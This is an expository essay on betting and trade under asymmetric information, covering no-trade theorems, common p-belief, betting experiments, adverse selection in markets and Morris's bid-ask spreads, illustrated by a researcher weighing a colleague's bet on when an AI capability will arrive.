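A public offer to bet can be worth making even if nobody accepts it. Someone who challenges a well-known sceptic online gets attention, and if she declines, he can call her a bluffer. He may have given little thought to the event itself, in which case his offer is weak evidence against her view. But someone known for winning bets has more to lose from a public defeat, and will presumably choose bets more carefully.

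Each of these motives gives the researcher a reason to accept, because it explains the offer without assuming that the colleague knows more than she does. But she can rely on such a motive only if she can recognise it, and a colleague who has seen test results can easily say he is betting for fun.

People who differ only in their information can still have a reason to trade if the new owner can act on what the trade reveals. *Information-based trade* (Bond and Eraslan, 2006) gives the example of a controlling stake in a company. Two states, α and β, are equally likely. The stake is worth 2 if the state is α and the owner takes action A, 1 if the state is β and the owner takes action B, and nothing otherwise. The buyer and the seller each receive a private signal of the state that is right three times out of four.

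If the seller's signal points to β, he would choose action B, and the stake is worth 0.75 to him. The buyer offers 0.8 whatever her signal is, and the seller accepts only when his signal points to β, so she learns his signal when he accepts. If hers pointed to α, the two states are now equally likely, and she takes action A and expects 1. If hers also pointed to β, the probability of β is 0.9, and she takes action B and expects 0.9. Both gain because she can base her decision on two signals and he had only one.

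A ticket on whether a capability arrives pays the same whatever its owner does, so this reason does not apply directly to the colleague's bet. But the researcher may have other decisions to make, such as whether to start a three-year project, and learning how many tickets he will sell her could help enough to be worth a small expected loss. *A model of rational speculative trade* makes a related argument. Its speculators are all rational, and they trade on private information alone because they can gain from experimenting.

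### Approximate common knowledge

In *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* (1996), Neeman used a handshake between two traders as an example of instant common knowledge. He contrasted it with a market maker who owns no shares and carries out an order to buy only if someone else has sent an order to sell. When the traders send their orders, they don't know whether there will be a trade. A prediction market that matches orders this way is more like the market maker than the handshake.

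Even where people talk face to face, requiring certainty at every level may be too much. In 1989, the game theorists Monderer and Samet proposed a weaker condition called common p-belief. Something is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Here p is a level of confidence, not anyone's credence in the event they are betting on.

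Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their credences are common p-belief, those credences differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, reduced the limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. For p = 0.9, the example has three states with probabilities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11, and a statement that is true in states 1 and 2. One person can tell only whether the state is 3, and the other can tell only whether it is 1. In state 2, the first person is certain of the statement and the second has a credence of 0.9, so their credences differ by 0.1, which is the limit.

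The same proof applies to the researcher, at 80%, and a colleague at 50% or below. If they share a prior, their positions can be common p-belief only if p is at most 0.7. So a slight doubt about whether the other person heard correctly, or meant what they said, can't explain a disagreement this large. If they have talked it over and both seem sure of the other's position, it is more likely that their priors differ or that one of them is reasoning badly.

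Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, proved a similar result with a different measure of how close people are to common knowledge. Roughly, they allow each person to make small mistakes about whether some situation has occurred, and they allow the fact in question to be false in a small part of that situation. The gap between two people's credences still has a limit, which depends on the size of these two errors. They also showed that people can reach approximate agreement by exchanging messages through a noisy channel.

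Trade is more sensitive to small doubts than agreement is. In his paper on speculative trade, Neeman showed that if rationality is common knowledge and the traders start from a Pareto-optimal position, no trader can strictly prefer trading to not trading, even if the trade itself is not common knowledge. But he also showed that if each trader has some small chance of acting against their own interests, then for suitable information partitions it can be common p-belief, with p arbitrarily close to 1, that both traders are rational and both expect to gain. If they are risk-neutral, there is no limit to how much they may trade.

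His example is a trader who reads the morning news on the way to work and arrives at nine every day with a plan. If he were ever late, a junior trader might buy a share that the senior trader had meant to sell. This matters even if he is never late, as long as some traders suspect that others may suspect that others may suspect he will be.

The economist Doron Sonsino had reached a seemingly opposite result, that common p-belief in a trade becomes impossible as p approaches 1. Neeman explained that Sonsino's traders value a bet as if the other person were certain to accept it, while Neeman's know that the other may refuse. The two results are also closer than they look, since Neeman agreed that for any fixed set of partitions, common p-belief in a trade disappears once p is high enough.

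### Glasner's objection to rational expectations

The economist David Glasner objects to the theorem's account of how people reason. In *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, on his blog Uneasy Money, he wrote that the theorem would have been a profound argument if Milgrom and Stokey had presented it as a reductio ad absurdum of rational expectations. The theorem implies that private information is never valuable and that nobody profits by trading on it, which Glasner considers obviously false.

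He also criticised the idea that traders can learn what others know from a change in price. A price can change for more than one reason, so a trader who doesn't know the reason can't infer much from the change. When the price of Ann's ticket rose from 50 to 75 cents, she could work out Ben's signal only because nothing except the signals could have moved the price. She would have learned less if a rich enthusiast might have been buying tickets for fun.

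Insiders do make money, as Glasner says, but many of the people they trade with need cash, enjoy trading or don't ask who is on the other side. The theorem assumes there are no such people. The insiders' profits therefore show that at least one premise is false, but it may not be rational expectations.

His criticism is more serious when someone tries to apply the theorem to an actual bet. Ann could reason as she did only because she had the table of signals and probabilities. The researcher has no such table, and she doesn't know which tests her colleague's company has run or whether he would have made the same offer if the results had been different. *Learning and belief based trade* raises a similar doubt about assuming a common prior, or shared beliefs about each other's strategies, when people are still learning how others behave.

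### Betting games in the laboratory

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell everyone the prior and remove any use for insurance. If people still trade, poor reasoning becomes a much more likely explanation.

Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, recruited 86 Princeton students for seven sessions of 20 rounds each. In every round, a computer paired the students at random, made one of each pair a seller and the other a buyer, and gave each student a private whole number from 0 to 100. The seller owned an asset that was worth the same to both. Depending on the session, its value was the average, the smaller or the larger of their two numbers. In some sessions, the seller named a price, which the buyer could take or leave. In others, the seller named a price while the buyer made a bid, and they traded at the seller's price if the bid was at least as high. All the students had to pass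 a quiz on the rules before they began, and they saw their opponent's number after each round.

Rational players should never trade in this game, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose some sellers ask a price P and some buyers accept it. Among them, the seller with the highest number and the buyer with the lowest are each the best partner the other can hope to meet. The buyer is right to accept only if the asset is worth more than P when these two meet, and the seller is right to ask P only if it is worth less, so they cannot both be right.

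The students traded between 16.7% and 31.9% of the time. The last two columns show the seller's average gain in points, first if every buyer had traded at the seller's price, and then for the trades that took place.

| Value of the asset | Trading method | Pairs who traded | Seller's gain if all had traded | Seller's gain per actual trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Take it or leave it | 31.9% | 13.9 | −4.6 |
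| Average | Price and bid | 26.7% | 9.8 | −4.2 |
| Smaller number | Take it or leave it | 24.2% | 15.1 | −5.4 |
| Smaller number | Price and bid | 16.7% | 19.4 | 7.7 |
| Larger number | Take it or leave it | 30.8% | 12.0 | −7.8 |
| Larger number | Price and bid | 21.7% | 8.1 | −12.8 |

Sellers would have made a good profit if buyers had accepted at random. But buyers were more likely to accept when they had high numbers, which was exactly when the asset was worth more, so sellers lost money under five of the six sets of rules.

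Carrillo and Palfrey compared the students with the players in a model called cursed equilibrium, who ignore the link between what other people do and what those people know. If the asset is worth the average of the seller's and buyer's numbers, a seller of this kind with the number 60 thinks it is worth about 55, because the buyer's number is 50 on average. In the model, the seller asks 65 and expects a profit of 10 from any buyer who accepts. But only buyers with numbers above 80 accept. Their average is about 90, so the asset is worth about 75 when it sells, and the seller loses about 10. To rule out a loss, the seller would have to ask 80, the most the asset could be worth.

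In the take-it-or-leave-it sessions, the model correctly classified between 80% and 88% of the buyers' decisions. It predicted that sellers would lose money only when the asset was worth the larger number, but they lost money under all three rules. Overall, sellers asked less than they should have according to the theory about 70% of the time. They showed no clear sign of learning between the first ten rounds and the last ten, even though they saw their opponents' numbers throughout and played both roles.

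These results support caution mostly for the person who names the price. In the take-it-or-leave-it sessions, buyers responded to offers and on average gained by accepting. Buyers with numbers below 50 rarely traded and generally lost when they did. Buyers with higher numbers would have missed easy profits if they had refused every offer because of a no-trade theorem.

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman had already studied a one-sided version of the problem in 1985. In their best-known example, a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owner, who knows the exact figure. It is worth 50% more to a buyer, who doesn't know the figure. If the buyer offers $60 a share, the owner accepts only when a share is worth $60 or less to him. In those cases a share is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 a share on average.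 Any other offer also loses at least a quarter of its value on average when the owner accepts, so the buyer should not make an offer, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

Carrillo and Palfrey list this study among those in which players don't fully realise that other people's choices depend on what those people know. They say in their introduction that these errors shrink significantly with experience, but in a later footnote they report little or no learning.

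Several experiments have tested bets like Ann and Ben's, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat ran one of the earliest. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, report that this experiment and two later ones found substantial betting where the theory predicts none, and that players learned surprisingly little over many trials. In one of the later experiments, players who declined the bet received a gamble instead of a fixed sum, so a taste for risk was unlikely to explain the result. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, found high rates of betting even in negative-sum games, where the players together lose money.

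One criticism of the earlier experiments is that refusing was always the right answer, so every mistake looked like too much betting. Students may also assume that the experimenters didn't invite them just to refuse every bet. Brocas and colleagues therefore designed games in which rational players should sometimes bet and sometimes refuse. Each game had three equally likely states, A, B and C. Player 1 could tell only whether the state was C, and player 2 could tell only whether it was A. If either of them declined to bet, both received a fixed sum.

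In one of the games, the fixed sum was 10 and player 2 would get nothing from a bet in state A, so he should refuse to bet in that state. When player 1 knows that the state is A or B, she should realise that a bet can go ahead only in B, where she would get less than 10, so she should refuse too. When player 2 knows that the state is B or C, he has to work through this reasoning, which requires him to consider his own payoff in state A even though he knows that the state is not A.

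Players had to click on a box on the screen to see the payoff in it, so Brocas and colleagues could check who had looked at what. Players made the rational choice about half the time when they needed only one step of reasoning about the other player, as player 1 does here, and about a quarter of the time when they needed two. Higher stakes made little difference. Only 12% of players usually looked at all the payoffs they needed and made the rational choice. Another 67% showed signs of not paying attention to the right payoffs.

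The researcher may also find it hard to judge how much her colleague knows. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, Spurlino (2026) uses an attention task and a two-player trading game to test how well people predict what an opponent knows, and argues that their ability to do so is limited. If that is right, the researcher could easily refuse a harmless bet or accept a dangerous one.

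In the experiment by Brocas and colleagues, the players who paid least attention and rarely made the rational choice earned the least. The most rational 12% were not the top earners, because in the harder situations they acted as if their opponents were equally careful and so missed chances to profit from their opponents' mistakes.

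## Adverse selection: the offer of a bet as evidence

The researcher must answer her colleague without knowing what he has seen or how carefully he reasons. The theory of adverse selection is about people in her position, who trade with a mixture of better- and worse-informed people and cannot tell them apart.

### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, argued that a new car loses so much of its value on leaving the showroom because owners soon find out whether they have a good car or a bad one (a "lemon"), while buyers can't tell. Good and bad used cars must then sell for the same price. Owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price, so most of the used cars on the market are lemons. The usual explanation for the loss in value had been that people enjoy owning a new car. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize,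 called the article probably the most important ever written on the economics of information.

When cars come in many grades, there may be no sales at all. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. As in Samuelson and Bazerman's takeover problem, buyers would get cars worth to them, on average, at most three-quarters of what they paid. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them.

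Akerlof also showed that if owners knew no more about their cars than buyers did, the cars would sell for somewhere between 1 and 1.5. So uncertainty prevents trade only if one side knows more than the other. Likewise, the researcher can't refuse the bet merely because the future of AI is hard to predict, since it may be just as hard for her colleague to predict.

The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance. As the price of health insurance rises, the people who still want it are increasingly those who expect to need it, and Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying it. In a footnote, he quoted a textbook on how insurers tend to scrutinize people who ask for health insurance before an agent has approached them. An unprompted offer to bet deserves similar scrutiny, because the person making it may know something that gives them an advantage.

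### The market maker's problem

Someone who faces adverse selection can still trade at the right price. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, studied a market maker, a dealer who posts one price for selling a share and a lower one for buying it. Some customers know more than the dealer about the share's value, while others just need cash or have savings to invest. The dealer loses money to the first group and has to make it back from the second.

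In their example, a share will turn out to be worth $1 or $11. Suppose both are equally likely, 20% of customers know which it is, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. The dealer then breaks even by selling at $7 and buying at $5. Of every ten customers, on average one informed customer and four others buy. The dealer loses $4 to the informed buyer and gains an average of $1 from each of the other four. If 40% of customers are informed, the dealer has to sell at $8 and buy at $4 to break even.

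The selling price of $7 is also what the dealer should think the share is worth after learning that a customer wants to buy it. On average, three of the five buyers buy when the share is worth $11 and two when it is worth $1, so the average value of a share sold is $7. Because the price already allows for the customer's decision to buy, that decision gives the dealer no reason to regret the sale.

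If high prices put off the ordinary customers, the dealer may be unable to break even at any price. In an example from Glosten and Milgrom, this happens when 30% of customers are informed, and the dealer stops selling. Such a market can stay closed for a long time, because without trades the informed customers' knowledge stays private.

### How this differs from the no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem requires everyone to know that everyone else is reasoning carefully, but adverse selection needs only one person to be cautious. The dealer's ordinary customers can be careless, and nobody needs to know what anyone else believes. The theorem also assumes that the starting position is Pareto-optimal. The dealer's market can't start from such a position, because the dealer depends on customers who have a reason to trade other than private information. Glosten and Milgrom point out that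 without such customers the no-trade theorem would apply, and the dealer would have to set the two prices so far apart that nobody traded.

Under the theorem's premises, the colleague would probably not have made his offer. With adverse selection, people do offer bets, and a cautious responder should accept some of them, but she has to estimate how likely it is that the person offering knows more than she does.

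### How much an offer should change a credence

Let E be the researcher's statement that the capability will not arrive before 2029, and p her credence in it before anyone offers a bet. Suppose a share λ of the people who might offer to bet against E know whether it is true, and they make the offer only if it is false. The others make the offer with probability r whether E is true or not. Her credence after an offer follows in three steps:

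1. If E is true, only an uninformed person would make the offer, so its probability is (1 − λ)r.
2. If E is false, an informed person would certainly make the offer and an uninformed person might, so its probability is λ + (1 − λ)r.
3. Bayes' rule weights these two probabilities by her credences that E is true and that it is false:

P(E | offer) = p(1 − λ)r / [p(1 − λ)r + (1 − p)(λ + (1 − λ)r)].

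Suppose 1,000 researchers each make a different statement with a credence of 0.8, and each has one colleague. One colleague in ten knows the truth and offers a bet only if the statement is false. One in twenty of the others offers a bet regardless. For the 800 true statements, 36 of the 720 uninformed colleagues offer a bet. For the 200 false ones, all 20 informed colleagues and 9 of the 180 uninformed ones offer a bet. Of these 65 offers, 36 concern true statements, so a researcher who receives an offer should lower her credence to 36/65, or about 0.55.

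The table gives the results for several values of λ and r when p is 0.8. The last column is the expected gain on a ticket that costs $50 and pays $100.

| Share who know (λ) | Chance that others offer (r) | Share of offers from those who know | Credence after the offer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4% | 0.77 | $27 |
| 10% | 5% | 31% | 0.55 | $5 |
| 20% | 50% | 9% | 0.73 | $23 |
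| 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.40 | −$10 |

She should refuse only in the last case. At even money, she breaks even when λ = 3r/(1 + 3r), which is 60% if r is 0.5 and about 13% if r is 0.05. At both break-even points, 37.5% of offers come from people who know, the same threshold as in the simpler calculation that started from her suspicion of her colleague.

She therefore needs to know how common informed people are among those who offer bets, not just in the population. That depends as much on how readily uninformed people offer bets as on how many people are informed. If only one uninformed person in 300 would propose a bet to someone they met at dinner, an offer at dinner should worry her even if just 1% of the guests could be informed. Easley and O'Hara (1987) make the same point about stock trading in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*. In their model, prices depend on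 the fraction of trades that come from informed people, not on the number of informed people.

The formula overstates how much most informed people know. Test results from an unreleased model, for example, might suggest but not prove that the capability will arrive. Suppose 20% of potential offerers have evidence that is right nine times out of ten, and they offer to bet against E when their evidence points against it. If r is 0.05, an offer lowers her credence to 0.52 instead of 0.40, and she should accept. So a small change in what she assumes about her colleague's evidence can reverse her decision.

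If an offer to bet lowers her credence, the absence of an offer should raise it. With λ at 10% and r at 0.05, if a colleague hears her say 80% and doesn't offer a bet, she should raise her credence to about 82%. She will seldom notice this evidence, because no event draws her attention to it. But if she lowers her credence after every offer and never raises it when no offer comes, she will end up too doubtful of her own claims.

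### Evidence from betting markets

A bookmaker's customers may know more about a horse than the bookmaker does. Shin (1991), in *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, found that the bookmaker should therefore set prices in proportion to the square roots of the horses' chances. If one horse has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, the first is four times as likely to win, but its ticket should cost only twice as much. The odds then imply that the favourite has about a 67% chance. Informed bets on the outsider are the greater risk because, if a winning ticket pays $1 and prices equal the horses' chances, the bookmaker loses 80 cents on a winning ticket for the outsider and only 20 cents on one for the favourite.

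Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, proposed a way to estimate the share of informed bettors from the odds. But according to Whelan (2025), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, these estimates tend to be too high, and often indicate insider trading where there is none, because they ignore bookmakers' ordinary profit margins and differences in competition. If λ is this hard to estimate from published odds, the researcher can hardly expect to know it for her own acquaintances. She can only check whether her decision would be the same across the values she finds plausible.

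Kalshi, an American prediction market, publishes which side of each trade made the offer and which accepted it. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found in *Makers and Takers* that people who accepted offers earned lower returns than people who made them. This isn't clear evidence that the people making offers knew more, because Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern with a model in which people who accept offers merely hold more extreme beliefs and everyone slightly overestimates small probabilities.

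In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) looked for informed trading more directly, using 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. One example is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet that Bezos would not attend, accepting offers that other people had posted. The price of a ticket that paid out if he attended fell from about 70 cents to 30. More generally, trades moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in markets about things like inflation or share indexes, which suggests that more of the traders in the first kind of market were informed.

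The researcher is in a similar position to the people whose offers the fraternity accepted, even though her colleague made the offer. He made it after she had announced a credence of 0.8, which came close to posting a price, and he chose to come forward. She also can't limit her loss by reselling for slightly less, as a share dealer can. Bartlett and O'Hara found that people who post offers on Kalshi usually hold their tickets until the outcome is known, so when they trade with someone better informed, they lose the whole difference between the price and the final $0 or $1. If her colleague knows that the capability will arrive, she will lose her entire $50.

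Still, the people posting offers on Kalshi made money. In markets about one person or company, they earned 1.91 cents per ticket, more than twice what they earned in the broader markets. Other bettors backed "yes" so eagerly, and were wrong so often, that their losses more than covered what the informed bettors won. Posting offers can therefore be profitable on average even when insiders are plainly active.

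### Heicklen's warning and its critics

*Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection* (2024), an essay by the former trader Ricki Heicklen on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to everyday life. If two restaurants look alike and only one has free tables, that one probably has worse food. Heicklen also describes a share that will be worth $100 if a merger goes through and nothing if it doesn't. You think the chance is 80%, so you offer to sell at $81, and someone buys. The buyer presumably thinks the chance is higher than 81%, and may have a good reason, so your expected profit is less than the $1 your estimate implied, and perhaps negative.

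The essay's original title suggested that any trade you get to make is not that good. One reader objected that most real trades leave the buyer better off, as when someone buys milk from a shop. Heicklen replied that he had claimed only that trades are worse than they seem before you allow for selection, and he later changed the title. Another reader suggested limiting the warning to trades that don't seem to create any value for the other person. This limit is sensible, but the warning still applies to a bet for money. A shop can profit from selling milk while the buyer also benefits, whereas the colleague can make money only if the researcher loses it. Unless he wants insurance or amusement, or simply disagrees with her, the comparison with milk shouldn't reassure her.

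Some readers also complained that economists use "adverse selection" more narrowly, for markets in which good sellers drop out, and that several of the examples involve no difference in information. They are right about the usual meaning, but the researcher's calculation doesn't depend on it.

A more useful objection concerned the investor Michael Burry. In 2001, he began buying shares in Avant!, a software company accused of stealing a competitor's code, at $12 each. He kept buying as the price fell to $2, and a takeover later paid $22 a share. If he had asked what the sellers knew that he didn't, he might have stopped. A reader who defended Heicklen replied that Burry should have asked, then concluded that he knew more than the sellers because he had studied the company so closely. By the same reasoning, if the researcher designed the leading tests of the capability and her colleague works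 in another field, she can reasonably set λ close to zero. But most people who lose such bets probably also thought they knew more.

### Strangers, open challenges and generous prices

*Red-Blooded Risk*, a book on financial risk, gives the example of a bet on whether there is life on Mars. The right price depends on whether you are betting with a loudmouth in a bar, a scientific expert or a little green man who has just landed in your garden. Few cases are so clear, and the researcher usually knows less about a stranger than about a friend. She may know where her friend works and certainly knows his habits. If he proposes a bet every week, r is high and his offer is weak evidence. If he has never proposed one before, r might be 0.01, and with λ at 10% her credence should fall to about 0.25.

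Someone who offers the bet to the whole field hasn't singled her out as an easy target, and he may be after attention. But other people have also had the chance to accept, as with the free table at the restaurant. Suppose that, if E is true, there was an even chance that somebody who knew this would have accepted by now and used up the money available. If the offer is still open, her credence should fall from 0.8 to about 0.67 for that reason alone.

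If the researcher issues the open challenge herself, the average value of her tickets can depend on how many bets she accepts. Suppose ten of her readers know the truth and would bet against her only if she is wrong, while ten others would bet against her in any case. She will have ten takers if she is right and twenty if she is wrong. If she accepts them all, she buys twice as many tickets when they are worthless, and on average each ticket is worth 67 cents instead of 80. But if she has promised to accept only one bet, she will find a taker whether she is right or wrong, so she learns nothing from finding one and the ticket is still worth 80 cents to her.

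An unusually generous price can make a bet worse. Suppose the colleague offers her the ticket for 20 cents instead of 50. Hardly anyone would sell so cheaply without inside knowledge, so r might fall from 0.05 to 0.005. With λ at 10%, the ticket is worth about 55 cents to her when offered at 50, but only about 15 when offered at 20. This assumes that an informed person would be just as likely to offer the lower price. Someone who knew the ticket was worthless would rather sell it for 75 cents to a person who has just said 80%, and might lower the price only after she hesitated. A low first offer could also come from someone who hasn't thought about the price. Another reason for care is that the colleague may have chosen the wording of the bet as well as its price.

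### Large and small stakes

Easley and O'Hara mainly studied the size of trades. At any given price, informed people want to trade as much as they can, while other people have no such preference. Suppose a ticket is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing, one trade in five comes from someone who knows which it will pay, and one in ten of the other traders wants to buy a large quantity. If informed buyers place only large orders, a market maker can sell small quantities at 50 cents a ticket but has to charge about 78 cents for large ones. An informed buyer would then make 50 cents on each ticket in a small order and 22 cents on each in a large one. If a large order is more than 2.25 times the size of a small one, it is more profitable, so informed buyers place only large orders and small orders carry no information.

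This gives a reason why a large bet would reveal more than a small one, as Borel's remark about poker implied. But it depends on informed people being free to bet as much as they like. An informed employee who would lose his job if anyone noticed the bet might keep the stake low.

Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, also on LessWrong, used an election as an example. You give each of two candidates a 50% chance, and a man offers to pay you $20 if the first wins, provided you pay him $10 if the second does. Rischel asked whether you should accept, and whether you still would if the stake were $10,000. Rischel thought the answer depends on how you interpret the offer, and that someone who proposes a large bet probably has a fair amount of information. But Rischel also warned that a person who adopts the other side's odds whenever anyone offers a five-cent bet won't lose money but will be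 very easy to fool.

Suppose a rival privately agrees with the researcher that the capability is 80% likely not to arrive in time, but wants her to stop saying so. If he offers her an even-money bet of five cents and she accepts, he expects to lose three cents. If she refuses and lowers her credence, he has changed her mind without losing any money. With a $10,000 bet, his expected loss if she accepted would be $6,000. Anyone can afford to offer a five-cent bet for any reason, so r is high for such an offer and she should barely change her credence.

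Rischel made the problem harder by imagining two superintelligences, Omega and Omicron, which can both predict the election and your behaviour. Omega mainly wants your money, so it looks for a bet that you will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants to mislead you, so it looks for a bet that you will refuse but that will push your beliefs the wrong way. You don't know which of them is making the offer, but if you are inclined to accept, it is probably Omega and you will lose, and if you are inclined to change your mind, it is probably Omicron and you will be wrong. Rischel concluded that you should neither accept the bet nor change your mind, even though you will still think that the bet is probably excellent. A reader called XelaP replied that a good enough predictor would foresee this and never approach you. People are much worse at predicting each other, but the researcher's colleague knows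 her a little, so what he expects her to do may affect which bets he offers.

Gwern, a writer who replied to Rischel's warning, pointed out that bookmakers face this problem every day. They worry about losing money to well-informed bettors, but they also want their bets, which are informative. So they limit such bettors to small amounts and then adjust the odds in response. The researcher could try something similar by accepting her colleague's bet for $20, refusing to raise the stake and lowering her credence a little. But a bookmaker sees thousands of bets and can find out which customers tend to win, while she may see only one bet from her colleague.

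## Refusing both sides of a bet

The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's example bought shares at $5, sold them at $7 and did not trade at prices in between. Many people treat bets the same way. The researcher might refuse to buy a ticket on her statement from one person at 75 cents, and later refuse to sell one to another at 85 cents. With a credence of 0.8, she would expect to gain 5 cents from either deal. No other credence explains both refusals, because she should refuse to buy only if her credence is 0.75 or lower, and refuse to sell only if it is 0.85 or higher.

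A person has a bid-ask spread in belief if she will buy a ticket at a low enough price and sell one at a high enough price, but will do neither at prices in between. One explanation is that people don't have definite credences about most things. *Radical Uncertainty*, a piece from the European finance forum SUERF, takes this view. Following the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, it holds that rational people don't bet on most things and that the right response to uncertainty is usually "I don't know". Someone who has never thought about AI may lack a definite credence about it, but the researcher has announced a number. Morris showed that someone with an exact credence can have a spread too.

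### Morris's model

Two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win the 2008 US presidential election. They have different priors, and each knows the other's. An outsider names the price, so they learn nothing from it. Each then says yes or no without hearing the other's answer, and the bet goes ahead only if both say yes.

Before answering, each sees a private signal, a number s between 0 and 1. The two signals are independent, given the result of the election. High signals are more common if the Republican will win (density 2s), and low signals are more common otherwise (density 2(1 − s)). Someone with a prior of 50% would think every value of s equally likely before seeing the signal, and would have a credence of exactly s in a Republican win afterwards. So signals near 1/2 are almost worthless, while those near 0 or 1 are nearly conclusive.

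These two have a reason to bet because, unlike Milgrom and Stokey's traders, they have not already made every worthwhile bet on their different priors. Each also has to worry about the other's private information, whereas the dealer had none.

The calculation is easier with odds than with probabilities. A credence of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. A signal of s multiplies a person's odds by s/(1 − s). Let b be the buyer's prior odds, c the seller's prior odds, and k = q/(1 − q) the odds that correspond to the price q.

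1. The buyer accepts if her signal is at least some threshold u, and the seller accepts if his is at most some threshold v.
2. The probability that the seller's signal is v or lower is v² if the Republican will win and v(2 − v) if not. His acceptance therefore multiplies the buyer's odds by v/(2 − v), which lowers them.
3. The probability that the buyer's signal is u or higher is 1 − u² if the Republican will win and (1 − u)² if not. Her acceptance therefore multiplies the seller's odds by (1 + u)/(1 − u), which raises them.
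4. At the thresholds, each of them is only just willing to bet:

b × u/(1 − u) × v/(2 − v) = k

c × v/(1 − v) × (1 + u)/(1 − u) = k.

Setting the two left-hand sides equal and simplifying gives

b/c = (1 + 1/u) × (1 + 1/(1 − v)).

For them ever to bet, u must be less than 1 and v more than 0. Both brackets are then greater than 2, so b must be more than four times c. Morris showed that when this condition holds, the equations have exactly one solution at any given price. There is also always an equilibrium in which both refuse because each expects the other to refuse. Morris assumed that people bet whenever an equilibrium with betting exists.

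Each factor of 2 arises because a person's acceptance doesn't reveal exactly what they saw. A buyer whose signal is exactly u has the weakest evidence on which she would buy. The seller learns only that her signal is u or higher, which is evidence at least twice as strong, in odds, as what she actually has. The seller therefore overestimates this buyer's evidence, and the buyer likewise overestimates the evidence of a seller who is barely willing to sell.

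### What the factor of four means

Suppose the buyer's prior is 75% and the seller's is 25%. Their odds are 3 and 1/3, which differ by a factor of nine, so they will sometimes bet. At even money, both thresholds are 1/2, and they bet about 19% of the time, compared with about 53% if each ignored the information in the other's acceptance.

With priors of 60% and 40%, these two will never bet, whatever they have seen and whatever price the outsider names. Their prior odds differ by a factor of only 2.25, and the factor must exceed four. Priors of two-thirds and one-third are still not enough, since they give a factor of exactly four. If the researcher's 80% were her prior, the colleague's would have to be below 50% for them to bet.

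The number four depends on the signals in this example, which can be as strong as you like. In the general version of the model, Morris proved only that two people never bet if the buyer's prior is no higher than the seller's. If the signals are weak, a modest disagreement can be enough for a bet. Suppose no signal could multiply or divide anyone's odds by as much as 1.5. Two people with priors of 60% and 40% would then always accept an even-money bet. Neither person's own signal could move them past 50%, and since both would accept whatever their signals were, neither learns anything from the other's acceptance. So before the researcher refuses on these grounds, she should ask how strong her colleague's evidence could be.

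### How wide the spread is

The table shows what a buyer with a prior of 75% would pay a seller with a prior of 25%.

| Buyer's signal | Her credence from her own evidence | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | She won't buy |
| 0.4 | 67% | 31 cents |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50 cents |
| 0.6 | 82% | 65 cents |
| 0.8 | 92% | 86 cents |

With a signal of 0.28, her own evidence would still give her a credence of 54%, but she wouldn't buy a ticket for even one cent. As the price falls, the seller accepts only when he has seen worse and worse news for the Republican, which cancels the benefit of the lower price.

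She also won't sell him a ticket at any price below $1. He started at 25%, so he would need very strong evidence to buy at a price she found attractive. So with a signal of 0.5, she refuses both sides at every price between 50 cents and $1.

Morris describes a spread with a price at each end, but in this example a person takes only one side against a given opponent. This buyer would sell only to someone whose prior was above 92%. An accuser who demands that the researcher name both a buying price and a selling price for the same colleague may be asking for a pair of prices that a careful reasoner wouldn't have.

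The seller's prior matters as much as his evidence. If his prior were 10% instead of 25%, a buyer with a signal of 0.5 would pay up to 70 cents instead of 50. He would be willing to sell after seeing almost any evidence, so she would learn little from his acceptance. It is therefore safer to bet against someone known to be stubborn than someone known to be open-minded.

Better information on either side tends to widen the spread. Suppose the researcher gets a more reliable source of evidence and her colleague knows it. She should now give her evidence more weight, which may make her more or less willing to bet. But he also becomes more wary of betting against her, so she should infer more from his acceptance. If her evidence favors neither side, only this second effect remains, and her spread widens in both directions. Better information for him also widens her spread if the weakest evidence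 on which he would accept points against his own side. If that evidence were more reliable, he would refuse, so he would accept only on evidence that is worse for her. When these effects conflict, the spread can widen or narrow.

### When a better price puts the buyer off

Morris's spreads are well behaved only if signals vary smoothly. He gave a counterexample in which each person sees either a good signal or a bad one, and the signal is right two times out of three. The buyer's prior is 5/6 and the seller's is 1/2. If the buyer sees a bad signal, the ticket is worth about 71 cents to her on her own evidence alone.

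At 70 cents, the seller accepts whatever his signal, because even after a good one he thinks the ticket is worth only 67 cents. She learns nothing from his acceptance, so she buys. At 60 cents, he would sell only after a bad signal. With two bad signals, the ticket is worth about 56 cents to her, so she refuses. At 50 cents, he still sells only after a bad signal, but the price is below that value, so she buys.

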